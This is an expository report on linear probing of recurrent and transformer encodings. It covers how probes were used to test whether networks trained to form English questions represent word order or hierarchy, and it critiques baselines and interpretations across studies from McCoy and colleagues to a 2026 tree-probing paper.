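# Linear probes of recurrent network encodings: what they show about linguistic structure and what they do not

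## Background: recurrent encodings, linear probes, and rules based on order or hierarchy

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal vectors. Researchers usually train the probe after the network has been trained, and they treat its accuracy as evidence about what the vectors contain. In work on language, the property is often grammatical, such as a word's part of speech or whether the subject is singular or plural. Many of the early experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and compress it into a vector of fixed length. The experiments require little computation, but a successful probe shows only that a property can be predicted from a vector. It does not show whether the network learned to represent that property or relies on it.

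The method took shape between 2016 and 2018. Researchers had already trained classifiers on the vectors of single words, as Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* describes. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) extended this to whole sentences in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, testing whether a sentence's length, words and word order could be recovered from its vector. Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and called the classifiers they added "probes". Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used the name "diagnostic classifiers" for the same method in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, which expands a 2016 workshop paper. Probes have stayed in wide use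 longer than recurrent networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

### Recurrent networks and their encodings

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and revises the list each time it takes in a word. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write the update in its general form as

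hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the vector that stands for word number t, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state before that word, and hₜ is the hidden state after it. The function f is the same at every step. Given "my walrus can giggle", the network starts from h₀, commonly a list of zeros, and combines it with the vector for "my" to get h₁. It combines h₁ with the vector for "walrus" to get h₂, and so on until the words run out. The final hidden state is the network's encoding of the sentence. It has the same number of entries after twelve words as after four.

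Networks differ in the function f, known as the recurrent unit. The experiments on question formation and arithmetic involve these:

- The simple recurrent network (SRN) has no gates. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave it a memory by copying the hidden state into a set of "context units" and feeding the copy back in along with the next input. A common form today is hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), where W, U and b hold learned numbers and tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1.
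- The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced, computes two gates at each word, that is, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale other vectors. Its update gate zₜ sets how much of the old state survives: hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ nₜ, where nₜ is a newly computed candidate state and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate.
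- Long short-term memory (LSTM), from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, carries a second vector, the cell state, from word to word; in the usual version, gates control what the cell discards, what it takes in and what it passes to the hidden state.

Gates help a network retain information from early in a sentence, which is hard for an SRN because it passes its entire state through tanh at every word. A GRU entry with an update gate of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of its old value. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, and Cho and colleagues got no meaningful results in preliminary tests with plain tanh units. The LSTM encoding is the final hidden state, so a probe does not have access to the cell state.

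A network that turns one sentence into another usually combines two recurrent networks, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), the encoder's last hidden state becomes the decoder's initial one. At each step, the decoder updates its state and computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. In the simplest procedure, it emits the highest-scoring word and takes that word as its next input, until it emits an end symbol. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 1,200 networks to form English questions, using this procedure and encodings of 256 numbers.

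In such a network with SRN or GRU units, the encoding is the only route from the input sentence to the output. All the information the decoder needs about the sentence must therefore be in that vector in some form, which makes it a natural place to probe.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this single vector was a bottleneck, especially for long sentences. Their remedy was attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder read the encoder's hidden states at every input word. Before each output word, a small scoring network gives every input position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The decoder then receives the weighted sum α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ. On English-to-French translation their system scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against 17.82 for an encoder–decoder without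 attention. (Their encoder also read the sentence backwards, so attention may not deserve the whole credit.)

Attention makes probe results harder to interpret, because even if the encoding lacks a property, the decoder may still get it from an earlier hidden state.

### The linear probe

To train a probe, researchers fix the network's weights, run the network on a set of sentences, and store each encoding with a label for the property they are studying. The probe then learns to predict the label from the encoding alone. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because a probe, though it has parameters of its own, must measure the network without changing it.

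A linear probe computes one score for each possible answer:

s = Wh + b

Here h is the encoding, W has a row of weights for each answer, and b has a constant for each answer. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoding plus a constant, and the probe predicts the answer with the highest score. During training, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities without changing which is highest, and the training procedure adjusts W and b to make the correct labels more probable. The training problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A probe that chooses among four answers from an encoding of 256 numbers has 4 × 256 weights and 4 constants, or 1,028 adjustable numbers.

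Take an imaginary network whose encodings have only two numbers, p and q, and a probe that has to say whether the auxiliary verb of a sentence's main clause is "can" or "will". Suppose that training has produced these scores:

- score for "can" = 2p − q + 0.3
- score for "will" = −p + 2q

| Correct answer | Encoding (p, q) | Score for "can" | Score for "will" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.3 | can |
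| can | (0.2, −0.3) | 1.0 | −0.8 | can |
| will | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.2 | 1.1 | will |
| will | (−0.5, −0.1) | −0.6 | 0.3 | will |

The two scores are equal along the line q = p + 0.1. The probe predicts "can" for points below the line and "will" for points above it. Neither number would be enough by itself, because a "will" sentence has p = 0.3, which lies between the two "can" sentences' values of 0.2 and 0.9, and q overlaps in the same way. Hupkes and colleagues considered probes better in this respect than the older practice of plotting the activity of single units, which misses information spread across several units.

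If the four sentences in the table are the training examples, a perfect score on them proves little, because a probe with enough weights can memorise them. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy on sentences the probe has not seen. Suppose a new sentence with the main auxiliary "can" has the encoding (0.1, 0.3). The probe gives "can" a score of 0.2 and "will" a score of 0.5, so it wrongly predicts "will".

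A linear probe can only draw straight boundaries. If the "can" sentences sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the "will" sentences at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the product pq separates them perfectly, but no choice of W and b does. To separate them, the "can" score minus the "will" score would have to be positive at both "can" points and negative at both "will" points. But this difference is a weighted sum of p and q plus a constant, so it adds up to the same total over the two "can" points as over the two "will" points. A probe with a nonlinear layer could separate them. Hupkes and colleagues preferred a linear probe because of this limitation, since they wanted the probe to read out information and the network to do the computing.

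A property is decodable when a stated kind of probe predicts it from the encoding, on new examples, better than a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can change whether a property counts as decodable. Adi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of two words came first in a sentence, given the vectors of the sentence and of both words. With 1,000-dimensional LSTM encodings, accuracy reached 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced the encoding with an average of the word vectors, which discards word order, accuracy still reached 70%, probably because some English words tend to come before others. The baseline for judging how well the LSTM encodes word order should therefore be nearer 70% than 50%.

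### Order and hierarchy in English questions

The words of a sentence form a string, and they also group into phrases that sit inside larger phrases. English questions show the difference. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?", and at least two rules produce that result:

- Order rule: move the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.
- Hierarchy rule: move the main auxiliary, the one that belongs to the main clause, to the front.

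The two rules produce different questions from "My walrus that will eat can giggle". "That will eat" is a relative clause inside the subject, and the main clause is "my walrus can giggle". The main auxiliary is therefore "can", although "will" comes first. The hierarchy rule produces the correct question, "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while the order rule produces the ungrammatical "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

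Such sentences matter to linguists because they bear on how children learn grammar. Simple sentences fit both rules, and Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences that distinguish them are so rare that a child may never hear one. Since children still learn the hierarchy rule, Chomsky inferred that they are born with a constraint that stops them from considering rules based on word order. This is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. McCoy and colleagues summarise the objections. Pullum and Scholz dispute the claim that children never hear the distinguishing sentences. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier showed that a learner with both kinds of grammar available will choose the hierarchical one, while Fitz and Chang attribute the structure of questions to the structure of their meanings. Recurrent networks offer another test because they have no such explicit constraint. If a network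 learns the hierarchy rule from simple questions, the constraint is not strictly necessary, though children might still have it.

Linguists call the order rule a linear rule, but that sense of "linear" is unrelated to the algebra of a linear probe. The probe in the worked example is linear, yet it predicts the main auxiliary, which depends on hierarchy. In this report, "linear" refers only to algebra. A probing target is order-defined if position in the word string determines it, as with the fourth word of a sentence, and hierarchy-defined if position in the sentence's tree structure determines it, as with the main auxiliary.

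### Three claims behind a successful probe

Researchers have drawn conclusions of quite different strength from results such as a linear probe recovering the main auxiliary from a network's encodings with high accuracy. Each conclusion needs its own evidence.

The most modest conclusion a probe can support is that the property is decodable, and accuracy on new sentences, compared with a suitable baseline, is enough to establish it. This does not show that the network added information, because the sentence already determines its main auxiliary and processing can only preserve or lose that information. Processing can, however, put the information in a more usable format. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would help someone who needs to run away. A probe's failure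 is harder to interpret than its success. Adi and colleagues started from the premise that a property no classifier can predict is not in the vector, then softened this to "not encoded in a useful way". The four points that a linear probe cannot separate show why the softer wording is right.

A stronger conclusion is that training made the property easy to read. Supporting it requires a comparison with something that lacks the training, such as the same network with random weights, because random weights can also make a property easier to read. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

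The strongest conclusion drawn from probes is that the network uses the property. A network uses a property in an encoding if changing the property there changes the network's output on a stated task in the expected way. Probe accuracy cannot show this because it is measured without the network's output. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. In early work, Hupkes and colleagues took high accuracy to indicate that the network computes the information in question, and Belinkov observes that early studies largely assumed that networks use such information. Barez and colleagues now list claims that a network uses a property among the inappropriate applications of probing, and recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by intervening on the network.

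## Choosing what to probe for: the main auxiliary, the fourth word and the subject noun

To test whether an encoding holds information about word order or hierarchy, a researcher has to probe for properties on which the two differ. McCoy and colleagues chose three words from each sentence: the main auxiliary, the fourth word and the subject noun. They expected networks that form questions by the order rule to hold information about order, and networks that follow the hierarchy rule to hold information about hierarchy. The conclusion that a successful probe supports depends on the target, and for the main auxiliary it is weaker than the definition of that word suggests.

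### Three targets from one small grammar

The main auxiliary, a hierarchy-defined target, moves about in the word string. The fourth word, an order-defined target, varies in its role in the tree: it can be the main verb, the determiner after a preposition, or a word inside a relative clause. The subject noun is the head noun of the subject, which is a hierarchical description. But every sentence in the experiment opens with a determiner and a noun, so the subject noun is always the second word and is order-defined too. The paper illustrates the targets with these sentences:

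| Sentence | Main auxiliary | Fourth word | Subject noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| my unicorns would laugh | would | laugh | unicorns |
| my quail with her yak will read | will | her | quail |
| his newt who can giggle could swim | could | can | newt |

Both kinds of description pick out the subject noun, so finding it with a probe gives no evidence for one over the other. Failure to recover the noun is more informative, because it means the encoding has not kept the noun in readable form under either description.

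The sentences come from two artificial fragments of English. In both, a noun phrase is a determiner and a noun, optionally followed by either a prepositional phrase such as "with her yak" or a relative clause such as "who can giggle". Every verb has an auxiliary. The "no-agreement language" uses "can", "could", "will" and "would", which go with any subject. The "agreement language" uses "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", which must match the subject in number.

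The grammar has 4 auxiliaries and 26 nouns, so there are 4 possible answers for the main auxiliary and 26 for the subject noun. The fourth word has 28 possible values: 18 verbs, 6 determiners and the 4 auxiliaries. It is a verb if the third word is an auxiliary, and a determiner if the third word is a preposition. After "who" or "that", it is either an auxiliary, as in "who can giggle", or a determiner, as in "that the newt will confuse".

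For each of the 1,200 networks, McCoy and colleagues trained one linear probe per target on encodings of 256 numbers. The probes for the fourth word and the subject noun have 7,196 and 6,682 adjustable numbers, more than the probe for the main auxiliary, because they choose among more classes. The encodings were divided at random, with 75% used to train the probe, 5% to decide when to stop training and 20% to measure accuracy. The baseline was chance, defined as one divided by the number of classes: 25% for the main auxiliary, 3.6% for the fourth word and 3.8% for the subject noun.

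### Does reading the main auxiliary require hierarchy?

McCoy and colleagues reason that, because the main auxiliary has no consistent position in the string, a network whose encodings reveal it must hold some hierarchical information. The weak point is the grammar. It has no recursion: a relative clause or prepositional phrase never modifies a noun inside another one. The language still has more than 10¹⁵ sentences, but in all of them a short rule over the word string finds the main auxiliary:

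- If the third word is "who" or "that", take the second auxiliary.
- Otherwise, take the first.

The rule works because a prepositional phrase contains no auxiliary and a relative clause contains exactly one. An encoder could apply it while reading by storing the first auxiliary and replacing it with the second if the third word was "who" or "that". A probe could then recover the main auxiliary perfectly from encodings that don't record which words form a clause.

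The short rule doesn't work for all of English. In "My walrus that the newt that will eat can see could giggle", the main auxiliary is the third one, and more nesting pushes it further back. The rule does seem to include some hierarchical knowledge, since it treats "who" and "that" as the start of a clause to skip. But this knowledge covers only one level of embedding, and a successful probe gives no reason to expect that the network could handle a second.

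The probe's simplicity does not exclude the word-string explanation either. In this grammar the main auxiliary is always the third, sixth or eighth word. Imagine an encoding of only twelve numbers, which record which of the four auxiliaries, if any, stands in each of those places. A linear probe can read the main auxiliary from it by giving an auxiliary 3 points for standing third, 1 for standing sixth and 2 for standing eighth:

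| Sentence | Third word | Sixth word | Eighth word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the newt **can** confuse my yak who will sleep | can | – | will | can, 3 to 2 |
| his newt who can giggle **could** swim | – | could | – | could, 1 to 0 |
| my walrus that the newt will confuse **can** giggle | – | will | can | can, 2 to 1 |

These weights give the right answer for every sentence the grammar allows, so a linear probe can find the hierarchically defined target from an encoding that records only words and their positions. A linear probe can also identify the fourth word from an encoding that stores each word by its grammatical role, using a similar ranking of weights.

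This reflects a more general difficulty. Reading a tree with ordered branches from left to right gives the string of words. This grammar also gives each string exactly one tree, so the string and the grammar together determine the tree. An encoding that preserves the string or the tree therefore preserves both, at least for a reader with unlimited computing power.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn this point into a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its syntax. If no two sentences receive the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much syntactic information as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, a language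 model that produces a vector for every word, but the argument also applies to a recurrent encoding as long as no two sentences have the same encoding. They conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but not the network, and that researchers should instead study how easily a property can be extracted, though they leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem and reject mutual information as the thing to measure. If a network gave every sentence its own integer, the integers would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, and they would be useless. What matters to them is how much a limited reader can extract. They build on a measure by Xu and colleagues, called V-information, where V is the family of probes the researcher allows. For a property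 Y and a representation R, the uncertainty that remains is

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f[R](Y) that any probe f in V can reach

where f[R](Y) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. The V-information is the amount by which R lowers the uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information, and it has the same value for all encodings that keep sentences distinct. If V contains only linear probes, it can have very different values for two encodings of the same sentences. Choosing V therefore amounts to making a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property.

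On this view, only a decoder of limited power can distinguish the three targets, and the twelve-number example shows that a linear probe is too powerful to distinguish them for some encodings. Recovering the main auxiliary is therefore weak evidence of hierarchy on its own. The evidence is stronger if a linear probe recovers the main auxiliary but not the fourth word, because then the encoding is not a list of words in order that the probe can read. One of the six architectures that McCoy and colleagues tested shows roughly this pattern.

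### A better baseline than chance

Chance is a weak baseline even for the fourth word. About 57% of the training sentences in the no-agreement language have a determiner in that position, and there are only six determiners. A probe that always predicted the same determiner would score nearly 10%, compared with 3.6% for chance.

For the main auxiliary the gap is much larger, because the natural rival to "the encoding holds the main auxiliary" is "the encoding holds the first auxiliary", and in most sentences these are the same word. They can differ only when the subject has a relative clause. During training, the networks either copied a sentence or turned it into a question, and McCoy and colleagues withheld the questions for sentences of this type. As a result, such sentences make up 24.3% of the training set in the no-agreement language. In the other 75.7%, the first auxiliary is the main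 auxiliary. Where the subject does have a relative clause, the two auxiliaries still match by luck a quarter of the time. A probe on an encoding that held the first auxiliary and nothing else would therefore score

0.757 + 0.243 × 0.25 ≈ 0.82

or 82%. This is the report's own calculation, not a figure from the paper, and it is valid only if the sentences used for probing follow the training mix, which McCoy and colleagues do not specify. In the agreement language the figure would be a little higher, around 85%. There the auxiliary in a clause like "who does sleep" has to agree with the same noun as the main auxiliary, so the two match more often.

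An accuracy of 80% on the main auxiliary is thus more than three times chance but is not evidence of hierarchy. The simplest fix is to score the probe only on sentences whose subject has a relative clause and whose two auxiliaries differ. On those sentences, an encoding of the first auxiliary scores 0% and an encoding of the main auxiliary scores 100%.

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues propose, uses all the sentences. It trains one probe on the baseline together with the encoding and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the encoding, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. The usual practice is to compare a probe trained on the encoding alone with one trained on the baseline, which can mislead when the two hold different parts of the answer. Suppose that an encoding records the main auxiliary only when the subject has a relative clause. A probe would get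 those 24.3% of sentences right and guess on the rest, for a total accuracy of 43%. That is 39 points below the baseline's 82%, even though the encoding records the main auxiliary in exactly the sentences where knowing the first auxiliary is not enough. In conditional probing, the probe with both inputs would score 100%, so the encoding would add 18 points.

The correction changed the results when Hewitt and colleagues tested ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers, on parts of speech. Their baseline was the vectors that ELMo assigns to words before it takes account of context. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of V-information for the first LSTM layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the baseline already contained.

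For some properties, a sensible baseline leaves little room for improvement. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five languages, and by less than 9%. Pimentel and colleagues consider part of speech an uninformative target because most words are hardly ambiguous in their part of speech. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT gave a higher estimate in all eleven languages, by 12% in English and less in the others.

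### Training the probe where both rules agree

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, changed the probe's training data rather than the baseline used to judge its score. They trained the probe only on sentences where the order rule and the hierarchy rule give the same answer, then tested it on sentences where the rules differ, as McCoy and colleagues had done with the networks. A probe that has learned to pick the first auxiliary will fail this test, however well it did in training.

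Lin and colleagues probed BERT, which Google released in 2018 and newer models have long since overtaken. Unlike a recurrent network, BERT processes all the words at once, through a stack of layers in which attention lets each word's vector take in information from the others. Each layer has one vector per word and there is no single encoding of the sentence, so the probe needs a different task. Lin and colleagues gave a linear probe one word's vector at a time, had it score how likely that word was to be the main auxiliary, and took the highest-scoring word as the answer. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 40,000 sentences such as "the cat will sleep" and "the cat will eat the fish that can swim". They then tested the probes on 10,000 sentences with the same structure as "the cat that can meow will sleep".

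They also separated the two descriptions of the subject noun. In training, the subject noun was always the first noun, as in "the bee can sting". The test sentences put another noun before it, either in a compound ("the queen bee") or as a possessor ("the queen's bee"). They also used a target defined by word order, the nth word of a Wall Street Journal sentence, with n from 2 to 9. The test sentences for this target only had to be new, because there was no rival rule to distinguish it from.

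| Target | 12-layer BERT | 24-layer BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Main auxiliary | nearly perfect in layers 4 to 11 | above 85% after layer 5 |
| Subject noun after a compound | nearly perfect in later layers | poor, below the 50% expected from guessing |
| Subject noun after a possessive | poor, with a slight rise in later layers | poor, with a slight rise in later layers |
| nth word | nearly perfect in layers 1 to 3; from layer 4 a sharp fall as n grows | – |

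On new sentences of the same type as the training sentences, the probes for the main auxiliary and the subject noun were nearly perfect at every layer, so differences between layers appear only in the stricter test. When a probe missed the main auxiliary, it almost always picked the first auxiliary. Lin and colleagues conclude that BERT's lower layers encode word positions and that its higher layers replace much of this with hierarchical information.

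It is harder to tell whether the successes reflect the vectors or the probe. Lin and colleagues argue that a probe given one vector at a time cannot compare words, so whatever distinguishes the main auxiliary must already be in that word's own vector. This seems right, but the distinguishing feature need not be the word's position in a syntactic tree.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes with one small nonlinear layer to identify nearby words from a word's BERT vector alone, choosing among 8,282 words. The best accuracy at any layer was 62.3% for the next word, 51.2% for the previous word, 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away. With BERT's input vectors, before any layer has mixed in context, accuracy for adjacent words was between 6% and 12%. They therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis",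 that the probe uses only the identity of neighbouring words, and argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should first be able to reject it.

The main auxiliary test does not reject it. The training sentences of Lin and colleagues include auxiliaries inside relative clauses on the object, such as "can" in "the fish that can swim", and the probe learns that these are not main auxiliaries. In their grammar, an auxiliary is the main one exactly when two conditions hold:

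- The word before it is not "who" or "that".
- The verb after it either takes no object or has a determiner right behind it.

These conditions involve one word to the left and two to the right, and they give the correct answer for every training sentence and every test sentence. So the data allow a third rule besides "first auxiliary" and "auxiliary of the main clause", and a probe could apply it using only information about nearby words. Nobody has shown that the probe does this. Recovering both conditions from a single vector with a weighted sum may be hard, and BERT's middle layers do well on the main auxiliary even where information about the nearest neighbours has begun to fade. The results for the subject noun, however, suggest local cues. The 12-layer model correctly rules out a noun that directly precedes another noun, which is easy to do from the neighbouring word, but it fails when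 "'s" stands between the two. Lin and colleagues suspect that BERT mistakes the "'s" for a shortened "is", which would make the possessor look like a subject, and they infer that BERT may rely on local cues instead of a unified structure for the sentence.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one the probe learns depends on its own bias as well as on which features are most prominent in the vectors. The probe's bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of probe, trained on the same sentences, handled compounds almost perfectly with one version of BERT and worse than chance with the other. A success therefore shows that a feature compatible with the hierarchy rule is more prominent in the vectors than one that marks the first auxiliary or noun. A failure shows less, because the vectors of the 24-layer model may well distinguish "queen" from "bee" in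 a way that the probe did not learn to use, since its training sentences never required it.

One way to find out is to add a second probe. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones. For comparison, they trained a control probe on examples of every kind and tested it on the same hard examples. In one experiment, the probe was given BERT's vectors for two words and had to predict the grammatical relation between them. On words more than four places apart, it reached at most 46% after training only on adjacent words, and at most 62% when the training set also included words two places apart. The control reached up to 85%, so a probe can recover long-distance relations from the vectors, but what it learns from short distances does not carry over well.

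A second experiment resembles the design of Lin and colleagues. Many words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can often be right by giving each word its usual tag. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained a probe only on words for which this shortcut works and tested it on words for which it fails. Depending on the layer, accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than with ordinary training and test sets. The control also lost 11 to 35 points, so a good part of the drop comes from the hard examples rather than the restricted training. Lin and colleagues had no such control, so either cause could explain their failures. Kunz and Kuhlmann caution that a failure to extrapolate does not show that the information is absent, but they consider false positives the greater danger in probing.

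### From shallow trees to deeper ones

The short rule for the main auxiliary works only because the trees in the grammar are shallow, so a natural test is to train a probe on shallow trees and try it on deeper ones. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *H-Probes* with language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They showed a model a binary tree with shuffled numbers on its nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes via a third. As the model wrote the path, they recorded its internal vector for each node in the answer.

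They reduced each vector to its 10 main directions of variation and trained two linear probes. The depth probe predicts a node's distance from the root as a weighted sum. The distance probe learns a matrix B such that, for two nodes with vectors x and y, the length of Bx − By matches the number of branches between them. The training trees had a depth of 1 or 2 (three or seven nodes), and the test trees had a depth of 3 or 4 (up to 31 nodes).

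Distance transferred well. In the middle and later layers of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the correlation between predicted and true distance stayed high when the model had answered correctly. Depth transferred poorly, with a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can represent distance through the relation between two nodes but needs a stable reference to the root to represent depth. They take the transfer of distance as evidence that the probe tracks real hierarchical structure rather than superficial statistics of small trees.

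But distance has the same flaw as the subject noun did as a target, because it can be defined by order as well as by hierarchy. On a shortest path through a tree, the number of branches between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the written answer. In the path "4 1 0 2", for example, nodes 4 and 2 are three branches and three places apart. A probe that used only positions in a correct answer would therefore transfer to deeper trees. Depth can't be worked out from position in this way, since a path may go up towards the root and down again, and depth is the property that transferred poorly.

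Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The probe did better when the model's answer was correct than when it was partly wrong, which Dawes and colleagues take as a sign that the structure matters for the task. A probe that read positions would show the same difference, because the positions and the branches no longer match in a wrong path. On mathematical word problems, where the "nodes" are steps of reasoning rather than stops on a shortest path, newly trained probes reached a correlation of 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. On a set of questions about several trees at once, the best correlations were 0.37 for distance and 0.91 for depth.

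Dawes and colleagues also removed the directions that the two probes had found from the model's vectors, and accuracy on the tree task fell about as far as when they removed the six strongest directions of variation in the model's reasoning. The model evidently uses something in those directions, but it may be position in the path rather than distance in the tree, since a model that writes out a path also has to track how far along it is. Their baseline, which shuffles the nodes of the tree, cannot distinguish the two explanations, because shuffling also breaks the link between distance and position. Paths through three nodes could distinguish them, because when such a path doubles back, places four apart in the answer can hold nodes that are only two branches apart in the tree, or even the same node.

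## What probes found in 1,200 networks that learned to form questions

The results only partly supported McCoy and colleagues' expectation that a network's encodings would match its behaviour. A probe could read the fourth word from the encodings of most networks that followed the order rule, but it could also read the main auxiliary from them.

### Training on sentences that fit both rules

The agreement language and the no-agreement language each had a training set of 120,000 different sentences. A marker at the end of the input showed whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. Because McCoy and colleagues withheld questions whose subject had a relative clause, the training set included sentences like "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak" only as sentences to copy. In all the training questions, the first auxiliary was also the main one, so the rules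 "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main auxiliary" both gave the correct answer.

Without the copying examples, a network could have learned that subjects never have relative clauses, and its results on the withheld questions would have been hard to interpret. The agreement language added another cue to hierarchy. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle", the auxiliary "do" agrees with "walruses", although "newt" is nearer.

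The six architectures were the SRN, the GRU and the LSTM, each with and without attention. For each architecture and each of the two languages, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks that differed in their random initial weights, for a total of 1,200. They tested each network on two sets of 10,000 new sentences. The test set had the same kinds of sentence and task as the training set. The generalization set had only the kind of question withheld from training, for which the two rules give different results.

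Most networks learned the training tasks well but produced very few of the withheld questions correctly. The best architecture, the LSTM with attention, got about 13% of them exactly right, and the others got less than 5%. Many of the errors did not involve the choice between the rules. Networks cut questions short, replaced a word with a similar one, or repeated a word, as in "does my walrus sleep sleep?"

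McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word of the output. In a question, this is the auxiliary that has moved to the front. It is enough to tell the rules apart if the sentence has two different auxiliaries, so the researchers left out sentences that used the same auxiliary twice. In the agreement language, they also required both auxiliaries to agree with the subject, since otherwise agreement alone would have revealed the answer.

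### Behaviour and probe results side by side

The table shows each architecture's behaviour alongside what linear probes could decode from its encodings. McCoy and colleagues plotted the probe accuracies and described them in words, so the last two columns give their descriptions. A dash means they did not comment on the result. The test scores are averages for the agreement language.

| Architecture | Test sentences exactly right | First word of withheld questions | Probe for main auxiliary | Probes for fourth word and subject noun |
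|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | 0.1% | little preference; often an auxiliary that is not in the sentence | good | – |
| SRN with attention | 94.2% | little preference; often an auxiliary that is not in the sentence | slightly above chance | – |
| GRU | 98.3% | first auxiliary nearly always | good | good |
| GRU with attention | 97.5% | strong preference for the main auxiliary | good | poor |
| LSTM | 99.9% | first auxiliary nearly always, in most networks | good | good |
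| LSTM with attention | 99.8% | first auxiliary nearly always, in most networks | good | good |

The SRN without attention scored so low on the test set mainly because it replaced words with others of the same part of speech. When McCoy and colleagues ignored such replacements, its score rose to 81%.

All six architectures fronted the main auxiliary more often in the agreement language than in the no-agreement language. McCoy and colleagues conclude that cues to hierarchy in the input make the hierarchy rule more likely. For the SRNs, though, guessing is a simpler explanation. In the agreement language, the two auxiliaries in a scored sentence are the only two that agree with its subject, such as "does" and "doesn't". A network that had learned only that the first word must agree with the subject could guess between them and be right half the time. In the no-agreement language, a guess among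 the four auxiliaries is right a quarter of the time. This explanation does not apply to the GRUs and LSTMs, which almost always chose one of the two auxiliaries in the sentence.

### A decodable property that does not decide the first word

The GRU without attention shows the clearest mismatch between probe results and behavior. A probe can decode the main auxiliary from its encodings, but the network begins nearly every withheld question with the first auxiliary. Someone who saw only the probe result might predict that the network follows the hierarchy rule, and would be wrong almost every time. Most LSTMs show the same mismatch.

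The copying task gives good evidence that the encoding contains the main auxiliary in some form. In a GRU without attention, the decoder gets all its information about the sentence from the encoding, and copying requires every word. About a quarter of the training sentences have a relative clause on the subject. If the test set has the same mix, the GRU copied about 93% of these sentences exactly, including both auxiliaries, even if all its errors fell on them. Showing that a linear probe can read the main auxiliary in these sentences would require the probe's accuracy on them alone, because a probe could score about 82% overall from an encoding of just the first auxiliary.

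The network's behaviour on this task shows that the identity of the main auxiliary does not determine the first word of the question. Concluding that the network does not use the main auxiliary would be too broad, because whether a network uses a property depends on the task. Copying a sentence requires its main auxiliary, and so does forming a question by the order rule. In "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", for example, the network has to write "can" as the second-to-last word.

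McCoy and colleagues infer that these networks can identify the main auxiliary but have misinterpreted the task as moving the first auxiliary. The probe results do not quite establish this, because the fourth word can also be decoded from the same encodings, which may therefore amount to a list of words and positions. In that case the probe, not the network, identifies the main auxiliary, having been trained to do so on thousands of labelled examples.

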